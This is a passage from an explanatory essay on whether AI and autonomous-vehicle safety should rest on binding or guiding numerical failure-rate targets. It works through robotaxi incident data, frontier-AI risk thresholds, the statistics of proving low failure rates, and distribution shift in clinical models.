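This kind of argument still needs numbers. If a fleet consulted its remote workers on 1,000 school buses a week and the workers were wrong once in 500 times, its cars would illegally pass two buses a week. The company would have to estimate that error rate and argue that it was low enough. Unlike with a binding target, the company proposes the figure, and the reviewer judges it along with the rest of the argument.

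### The paperwork objection

Critics see this freedom as the main weakness. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* says that under UL 4600, a safety standard for these vehicles, whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. It also warns that companies mainly interested in compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions as cheaply as possible. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions" and produce plans that change nothing. Even an honest company can fail, because a careful development process gives less assurance for machine learning than for ordinary software. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

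Supporters reply that somebody other than the company has to check the work. Coglianese and Crum want auditors to have access to information about a system's training and operation, because auditors can't judge a plan from the plan alone. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes redefining a safety case so that the company must show that it meets constraints set by the people its product affects. Independent investigation can also uncover a lot, as NTSB's account of the remote worker's mistake shows, but it is slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and NTSB can only make recommendations.

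Reporting from real use is meant to catch what reviewers miss. In Austin it worked largely because the school buses had cameras that recorded passing vehicles. Koopman suspects that the same thing happened unnoticed in places without such cameras. According to IIHS, even the study that found 68% fewer crashes concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Without better data, a regulator could approve a weak safety case and not find out for a long time.

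Companies may also take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Koopman and Widen would make the manufacturer responsible whenever a computer driver does something that would be negligent if a person did it. An injured pedestrian could then sue because the car ran a red light, without having to prove a defect in its software. But US law on this is unsettled, and the threat of a lawsuit is weak until somebody gets hurt.

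Fines can come sooner. About 98% of the drivers whom Austin ticketed for passing a school bus in the first half of the school year didn't get a second ticket, according to police figures quoted by Koopman. Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars had 24 violations, a rate of about 12%, which Koopman compares with roughly 1% for the city's human drivers. Some of the gap probably arises because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more buses. The district had no power to make the cars stop, and the duty to drive safely didn't specify how many violations would justify suspending the service.

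## The case for numbers that guide but do not bind

A regulator could publish a figure for how often robotaxis can illegally pass school buses, say one pass per 10,000 stopped buses, and require a company to measure its record against it. Exceeding the figure would count against the company but would not automatically ground its fleet. An official would look at the rest of the evidence before deciding what to do.

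Koessler and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), make a detailed case for using numbers as guides rather than binding limits. They discuss risk thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models. These thresholds limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, one might be that a new model must not raise the probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Such a threshold is harder to check than a failure rate because it depends on what criminals and their targets do as well as on the model.

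They see three advantages in such limits. A regulator that states every limit in expected deaths can hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. Companies stay free to find cheaper or better safeguards. And a company that has to name its limit before it sees the risk estimate can't decide afterwards what counts as acceptable.

### Four objections to risk thresholds

The main problem is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, so estimates depend on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. Koessler and colleagues suggest better methods and more data on near misses and small-scale harm, but don't claim this solves the problem yet. Experts raised the same difficulty at a meeting described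 in the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, though some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

A general-purpose model also has too many uses for its developer to foresee, or fairly answer for, all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem, since causing harm isn't always enough to make someone liable. Regulators could likewise limit a threshold to certain effects, such as large-scale harm from a single event where no downstream company can be held responsible.

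Thresholds also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require outside assessors who each estimate the probability of only one step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. Assessors who see only one step would find it harder to aim for a total below the threshold. But small biases compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If five assessors each put their probability 20% too low, the combined estimate will be about two-thirds too low. Splitting up the work therefore gives little protection if the company picks all five.

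Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which means making judgements about the value of a life or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer, much as Levy and Perl do, that companies already make this decision without stating it. This argument supports having a number but doesn't settle how binding it should be.

Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards), and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Testers can measure a model's abilities with much less uncertainty than its risk. The risk threshold should inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it. A company could keep a capability threshold that the risk estimate suggests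 is too loose if the model's benefits are large or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

### Have the estimates improved?

Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role once estimates become more reliable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how far off that still is. In it, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate companies' cyber thresholds into expected harm, using this formula for each type of attack:

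expected harm per year = number of attacks × probability of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $50,000, for a total of $10 million. If an AI raised the number of attacks to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, it would add $8 million, bringing the total to $18 million. The inputs to such a calculation are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative and don't let the result determine release decisions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a figure.

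*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current methods for modelling AI risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models nevertheless asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, without defining that phrase.

Schuett, whom GovAI's staff page now lists as Jonas Freund, has moved a little towards firmer thresholds. He co-wrote *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that proposes categories of expected harm with safeguards and responses fixed in advance. He also led *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), in which 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22), but their average was exactly 0 on whether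 exceeding one should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release. They also agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), which is hard to reconcile with that neutral average. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea in the first place, so it is weak evidence that experts favour them.

All this work concerns advanced general-purpose AI, and much of it deals with catastrophic misuse. Testers can measure a chest X-ray program's errors directly, so the main argument against a binding limit is much weaker there.

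### Five ways to use a number

Regulators can give a number different amounts of force. Suppose an ambulance service gets 200,000 calls a year, of which 20,000 are life-threatening, and an AI rates how urgent each call is. It underrates 4% of the life-threatening calls, or 800 a year. Human call handlers would underrate 5%, or 1,000. If one in 100 of these mistakes leads to a death that a faster ambulance would have prevented, the AI's mistakes cost 8 lives a year, compared with 10 for the human handlers. (These figures are hypothetical.)

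The government could set a policy goal of at most 5 such deaths a year and use it to check its own rules, as US nuclear regulators do with their safety goals. Suppose the rules require a nurse to phone back everyone whose call gets a low rating. If the nurses catch half of the AI's mistakes in time, 4 people die and the rule is strict enough. If they catch only a quarter, 6 die, and the government has to tighten the rule, perhaps by requiring the nurses to call sooner. The developer never has to show that its AI meets the goal.

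With an indicative figure, the developer must address the number. Five deaths correspond to 500 underrated calls, so official guidance might suggest a limit of 2.5%. This AI exceeds that limit, but the developer could still get approval by showing that the nurses bring the rate for the whole service down to 2%. The EU's footnote on driverless vehicles gives manufacturers similar freedom. The regulator could also reject an AI that underrates only 2% of calls if most of its mistakes affect callers who speak little English.

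A third option is a duty to measure and publish error rates, without requiring a particular level. The ambulance service would compare the AI's ratings with what crews and hospitals later found. To measure a 4% error rate to within about 1 percentage point, it would need around 1,500 life-threatening calls. Only one call in ten is life-threatening, so it would have to follow up about 15,000 randomly chosen calls. Other cities could then compare products if every service defined an underrated call the same way.

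A relative benchmark would require the AI to do at least as well as trained call handlers on the same recordings. This AI would pass, but the comparison becomes harder once the AI has replaced the handlers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI developers compare their models with humans, some with their own earlier models and some with competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which overall risk rises unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. If the regulator compared each update with the previous version and tolerated 10% more mistakes each time, the AI could underrate 6.4% of life-threatening calls after five updates. It would have passed every comparison and still become worse than the people it replaced. Keeping the handlers' original 5% as a permanent baseline would prevent this.

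The regulator could also make a number binding only for the part of the task with a clear answer. Ambulance crews can establish whether a patient's heart has stopped, whereas two doctors might disagree about how urgent a case of back pain was. The regulator could require the AI to recognise at least 90% of cardiac arrests, and issue guidance for everything else. If the regulator demanded 95% confidence that the AI met this target, as the US rule for glucose monitors does for its own targets, the AI would have to recognise about 370 of 400 recorded cases.

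### Guides that harden into limits

Opponents of numerical targets doubt that a guide would stay non-binding. If a caller dies, an official who approved an AI with a 3% error rate when the guidance suggests 2.5% will have to explain that decision, while one who approved an AI with a 2% error rate probably won't. Officials therefore have a reason to treat the guide as a limit, and developers who expect this won't risk using another method. The Breakthrough Institute predicts much the same for the benchmarks in US nuclear licensing.

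A guide can also become a safe harbour, a standard that protects anyone who meets it. A developer whose AI underrates 2.4% of life-threatening calls could stop improving it and tell a court that it had done what the regulator asked. Participants in the OECD meeting also said that "quantification bias" can hide how much a threshold depends on value judgements.

The best answer to the safe-harbour problem is to combine the guide with a duty to keep reducing risk, as Britain's HSE does. The developer at 2.4% would then still have to make any reasonably practicable improvement.

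That duty doesn't stop officials from treating the guide as a limit. A regulator could publish its reasons whenever it approves a product that exceeds the figure, to show developers that other methods are open to them. If it approves no such product for several years, the figure has become a limit in practice, and the regulator should either defend it as one or change it. A guide that becomes a limit does less damage when good evidence supports the number. The danger is that a rough guess becomes compulsory through habit, without anyone deciding that it should.

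### Numbers without consequences

Supporters of binding targets worry instead that if thresholds were only advisory, a company under commercial pressure could nearly always find a reason to go ahead with a release. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants "strict risk thresholds" for advanced AI, as for other high-risk technologies. But Koessler and colleagues expect companies to weigh a threshold alongside other considerations, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

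A voluntary commitment can easily give way, as one made by the AI company Anthropic did. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that it would fall behind less responsible competitors if it slowed down alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk and explains why the company went ahead. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports, but Williams and Freund point out that the policy requires review only under narrow conditions.

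Williams and Freund still came to view the new policy more favourably, because they prefer open reasoning to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument against automatic consequences when a company judges its own models, but it is much weaker against a legal limit, because an outside laboratory could measure the models and competitors would face the same rule.

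A stronger defence of guiding numbers is that exceeding one can have definite consequences short of a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company could have to commission further outside tests, or notify its board or the regulator, either of which might have the power to veto the release. If the ambulance service's AI exceeded 2.5%, the developer might have to report this within a week and pay for an independent review. Switching the AI off automatically would be a mistake, because the human handlers who took over would underrate 200 more calls a year, and two more people would die.

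But Koessler and colleagues don't specify how reliable estimates must be before thresholds should carry more weight, so a company that prefers guidance could argue for it indefinitely. A regulator could set the condition in advance. It might announce that the 2.5% figure will become binding once two laboratories, testing the same AI on separate samples of calls, get results within half a percentage point of each other.

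## Can a low failure rate be shown before deployment?

A binding failure-rate target is useful only if developers can show that their systems meet it. The amount of testing this takes depends mostly on how low the target is.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs enough clean trials that a system failing at rate p would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

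(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 uses without a failure, and showing one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The rule also applies to failures per hour or per mile.

At 95% confidence, the tester needs about 3 ÷ p trials if none fail, 4.7 ÷ p if one fails, and 6.3 ÷ p if two fail. At 99% confidence, a test with no failures needs about 4.6 ÷ p trials.

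A developer also needs a system much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails at half the permitted rate would average 1.5 failures in a test of length 3 ÷ p, and would have none only 22% of the time. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, a system would fail the test about one time in four.

### Thirty million hours without a death

The EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles is one death in 10 million hours of operation. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour. A test fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would take 34 years.

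Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, or about 13.6 million hours at 20 miles per hour. At least one crash involving a Waymo was fatal. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour killed a man in San Francisco in January 2025 when it hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light.

The Waymo was not at fault, but Ciuffo and colleagues describe the EU's limit as counting the deaths of road users involved in accidents, with no mention of fault. If this was the only death, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.7 deaths per 10 million hours, which is within the limit, but the upper 95% bound is 3.5, which is above it. Leaving the death out lowers the bound only to 2.2, which is still above the limit. Waymo's whole driverless record is therefore too short to show whether it meets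 the limit.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would have taken about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but with one death the requirement rises to about 435 million. The company considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of deaths.

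Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a low injury rate takes less driving to show. The table applies the rule of three to several outcomes. The first three rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the cities where it operates, so they aren't strictly comparable with the national death rate.

| Outcome | Rate to beat, per million miles | Miles without such a crash needed to show a lower rate |
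|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death, US average used by Kalra and Paddock | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Death, EU figure at 20 miles per hour | 0.005 | 600 million |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps of this size.

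The comparison could still be unfair. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That estimate comes from national data and may not fit Waymo's cities. Without the adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. IIHS, which used about 50 million driverless miles, found 81% fewer. It also found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was too small to establish much.

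None of this crash data was available before Waymo launched its service. The company uses other means, including a safety case, to decide whether software is ready, then checks those decisions against the crash record. The record also combines many versions of the software. If the current version had driven a tenth of the miles, those 27 million miles would be enough to compare serious injuries but far too few to compare deaths.

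A regulator could respond by limiting how much a new system drives. After a million test hours without a death, the upper bound is 3 deaths per million hours. If the regulator then allowed another 100,000 hours and the true rate equaled that bound, the system would cause 0.3 deaths on average. Each stage without a death could justify a longer one. The public would bear some risk while the evidence was collected, but the regulator would know roughly how much.

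### The arguments of 1993

Software engineers had this debate long before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

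Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by recording how a program improves as they fix its bugs and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten tests a second.

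Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing improves reliability more slowly as it continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so testers fix them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

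A fix can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network raises the same problem, probably in a worse form, because it can change the network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original mistake.

These arguments apply to any system that testers judge only by its inputs and outputs, which includes most AI. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

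Both papers still leave room for numerical targets. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable not to quantify the risk from software when engineers quantify the other risks. They also defend one failure in a billion hours as a sensible aim, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. They object to claiming that a program has met the target when nobody can show that it has.

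They also point out that some human work fails quite often. In robotic surgery, for example, a moderately reliable machine could reduce the risk, and a moderate failure rate is much easier to test than a very low one. The same is true of many other AI systems. If human call handlers underrate 5% of life-threatening emergencies, a developer can use a few hundred or a few thousand calls to show that its software does better.

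Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation target takes about 1.3 years instead of a million. Software that reads X-rays comes closer to meeting these conditions than a car does, because a computer can score thousands of stored scans in an hour, though each scan needs a confirmed diagnosis.

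### Does Levy and Perl's test reach one in a billion?

Levy and Perl would certify a system at a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They point out that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the result. For measurements between 0 and 1, the inequality gives this upper bound at 99% confidence:

true average ≤ measured average + √(4.6 ÷ 2n)

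Even if the measured failure rate is zero, the second term must be no more than one in a billion, which requires n = 4.6 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A laboratory testing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years.

The simple count needs only 4.6 billion failure-free trials, which the same laboratory could finish in 77 minutes. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it allows for any spread of results between 0 and 1, while the simple count uses the fact that results vary little when failures are rare.

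| Limit to show | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Samples under Hoeffding's inequality, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

At a failure rate of one in a billion, the inequality requires 500 million times as much data as the simple count, so no system could get the certificate in the example, however safe it was. A tester can reduce the requirement by assuming that every image's failure probability lies in a narrow range. But that rules out rare images on which the system does very badly, and those are the images a safety test needs to find.

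Switching to the simple count would fix the arithmetic, but the 4.6 billion trials would still have to be independent. If a laboratory took 100 photographs of pedestrians and made 46 million altered copies of each, it would learn very little about other pedestrians. It would need billions of different scenes, each with a known answer.

On the bell curve that RoMA fits to a network's confidence scores, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 altered copies seldom contains anything much beyond three, so it doesn't test whether the curve is accurate at six. Suppose one copy in 100,000 triggers an unusual fault. A sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time, even though the true failure rate would be at least 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit. Levy and Perl themselves warn that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and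 lead to an unsafe system being certified.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover this error. It allows for the choice of images but takes the failure probability calculated for each image as correct.

The test also skips images that the system gets wrong from the start, so the full failure rate is:

share wrong at the start + (share right at the start × failure rate when disturbed)

If a braking system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear, undisturbed images, its full failure rate is at least one in 1,000. It could still get a certificate for a failure rate of one in a billion, because the certificate covers only the last term.

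Finally, somebody has to convert the hourly limit into a limit per image. At ten images a second, the limit would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image if every failed image caused a braking failure. The simple count would need 170 trillion images without a failure. Not every failed image would affect the braking, so a regulator would also need a model of how image errors lead to braking failures, and evidence for that model.

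These problems are much smaller at modest limits. A developer could show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with about 4,600 independent scenes and no failures, without relying on a bell curve. Levy and Perl's separation of the political choice from the technical test would work just as well at such limits. Their method is a poor basis for a limit borrowed from aviation, but that isn't a reason to reject binding limits for systems whose failures testers can count.

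### Starting from prior evidence

A developer usually has some evidence about a system before testing it, such as results from an earlier version or evidence that its engineers worked carefully. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to take this evidence into account while assuming the worst about everything else.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a vehicle causes at most one death in 100 million hours. The EU's figure is ten times looser, at one in 10 million. The least favourable possibility that fits this belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 100 million and a 10% chance that it is just above the EU's figure. After T hours without a death, the odds that the vehicle is within the limit are at least:

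(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^((10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸) × T)

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8.3 million hours (166 million miles at 20 miles per hour) instead of 30 million hours.

The method also assumes that the assessor's 90% is justified. If 50% would have been more accurate, the same calculation requires about 33 million hours, and the saving disappears. A company that chose its own starting figure could shorten its test by being optimistic, so a regulator would have to set the figure or make the company defend it. The method at least requires the assessor to state how much of the final confidence comes from the test and how much was there before.

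### Simulation

Ciuffo and colleagues describe two uses of simulation that EU authorities could accept. A manufacturer can run many versions of individual traffic situations, weighted by how often they occur, or replay whole recorded trips with new software.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 hours of city driving. A test fleet might wait years to see it happen. A simulator can stage it 100,000 times with different speeds and distances, and if the car hits the child in 200 of them, the estimated rate is 0.002 ÷ 100,000, or two collisions in 100 million hours. (These figures are invented.)

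The estimate assumes that the simulated children look and move like real ones, that the simulated sensors have the same weaknesses as the car's, and that a child runs out once in 100,000 hours. If children run out ten times as often near schools, the collision rate there is ten times as high. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however dangerous. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that data on the most severe crashes are limited and hard to match to the conditions in which a particular vehicle will drive.

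Replaying recorded trips avoids inventing the traffic, but the other drivers in a recording don't respond to what the new software does. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind will carry on as before and may "hit" the car in the simulation.

Waymo also reports a test on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids some common causes of death, such as speeding. The test can't reveal deaths that only a computer driver would cause, because it used only crashes that involved human drivers alone.

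### Splitting a failure into independent causes

Developers can also build a system that fails only when two parts fail together, then test each part separately. Suppose one part of a car's system recognises pedestrians with cameras, another does so with radar and lidar, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both parts will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Showing each part's rate takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, and one car can test both at once. Testing the combined rate directly would take 300 million hours.

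The manufacturer needs fewer test hours only if it assumes that the sensors fail independently. To test this assumption, it could check how often the radar and lidar also fail when the camera does. The combined failure rate is one per 100 million hours only if all three fail together in at most one of every 10,000 camera failures. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30,000 camera failures in which the other two sensors never both failed. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, the same as the direct test.

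Some safety systems combine separately written programs and assume that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify this assumption at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it aren't strong enough to replace experimental evidence. Still, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions can be expected to make software somewhat more reliable than using one.

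Ciuffo and colleagues accept the approach if the manufacturer can establish "a certain degree of statistical independence" from the system's design. Using both cameras and radar helps because they have different physical weaknesses. But engineers may train both systems on data from the same cities, and both may then fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume. A cautious regulator could give credit for a backup without multiplying the two failure rates as if the failures were independent.

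### Near misses and less serious harm

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide data sooner. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest searching simulated trips for events where the vehicle almost breaks a safety requirement, then testing variations of those events. A regulator could also count how often cars brake suddenly or pass very close to pedestrians, and use those counts to estimate deaths.

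This assumes a stable relationship between near misses and deaths, but Waymo's figures show how uncertain such a relationship can be. If the national death rate applied on the streets used for the human comparison, very roughly one in 20 of the human drivers' crashes with a serious injury or death would be fatal. At the same ratio, Waymo's three serious crashes would imply about 0.15 deaths, or one per 90 million hours, which is far better than the EU's figure. But Waymo's counting rules suggest that the San Francisco death is one of the three, which would make the fatal share one in three.

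With only three crashes, that could easily be chance, but it could also have a systematic cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. If Waymo's software prevents most of the crashes it could cause but can't stop a speeding driver from hitting the car, the remaining crashes may be fewer but more deadly, which a count of near misses wouldn't necessarily show.

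Near misses are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating death rates. When Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, the incidents revealed a danger before any child was hurt, even though nobody could have calculated a death rate from them.

### Rare behaviour in language models

Once deployed, a chatbot may answer millions of times as many questions as it did in testing. If it gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers, a test with 10,000 questions will miss the behaviour 99% of the time.

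Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare, unwanted behaviour from a smaller test. For each question, they estimate the probability that the model will respond in the unwanted way, even if it didn't do so in the test. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add questions, and extend that trend to larger numbers of questions.

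For example, the riskiest of 100 questions might have a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure, the riskiest of 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 10,000 a probability of 10⁻². The exponent halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so the developer should expect the riskiest of 100,000 questions to have a probability of about one in ten. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

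The method assumes that the trend continues and that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. The second assumption fails if people deliberately search for wording that gets around the model's safeguards. The forecasts are also not upper bounds with a stated confidence level, so a regulator could use them to decide where to test further but would have trouble basing a certificate on them.

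Levy and Perl (2026) report a different kind of extrapolation, in which a method called RoMA estimated how often a language model's output would stay stable when its input contained random typing errors. The two estimates were 94.44% and 93.94%, and exhaustive tests gave 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were close even though the scores often don't follow the bell curve that the method requires. But the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is equal to 17 failures in 10,000. That would hardly matter if the limit were one failure in ten, but it is 17 times a limit of one in 10,000.

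## Does a measured rate hold once a system is in use?

A failure rate describes a system together with the inputs it received. Suppose a program types up doctors' dictated notes and gets a drug's name wrong in 0.1% of quiet recordings and 1% of noisy ones. (These figures are invented.) If 10% of the test recordings are noisy, the overall rate is:

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 1%) = 0.19%

The program meets a limit of 0.2%. An emergency department then buys it, and 60% of the recordings there are noisy:

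(0.4 × 0.1%) + (0.6 × 1%) = 0.64%

That is more than three times the limit, even though the software is the same. Statisticians call this kind of difference between the inputs used in testing and those met in use "distribution shift".

A change in the mix is fairly easy to handle if the tester measured both rates, because a buyer who knows its own mix can recalculate the overall rate. A regulator could also apply the limit to each group separately, since a program that met it in both groups would meet it in any mix of them. But each group would need its own test of about 1,500 recordings with no mistakes, and someone would first have to identify the groups. Recalculating also doesn't help when the rate within a group changes, for example because doctors start prescribing drugs with unfamiliar names.

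### New hospitals and new road layouts

In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells software for hospital records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version used fixed coefficients, so it didn't adapt to a hospital's own patients.

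Researchers often judge a sepsis prediction model by the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside evaluations of the first version of Epic's model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. In at least one of them, the model did slightly worse than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also performed worse, and less consistently, in independent studies than in Epic's own figures.

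New conditions probably explain only part of the gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also point to the first version's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by flagging patients the staff already suspect are infected.

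Epic's second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had all done this. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. Its performance still varied widely between sites, as the table shows for alarms set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study at each site. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before the model had the blood test it needs. The last column is recalculated to count them as missed.

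| Health system | Alarm threshold (score from 0 to 100) | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 48% |

If a regulator had approved the model with Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the study's cases at Michigan. Under a 10% limit on false alarms, with the same 60% sensitivity, the model would have passed at two sites and failed at the other two. Local tuning, which many hospitals don't have, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

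Road conditions can change faster than a hospital's patients do. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones. The DMV said the latest entry into a construction zone happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

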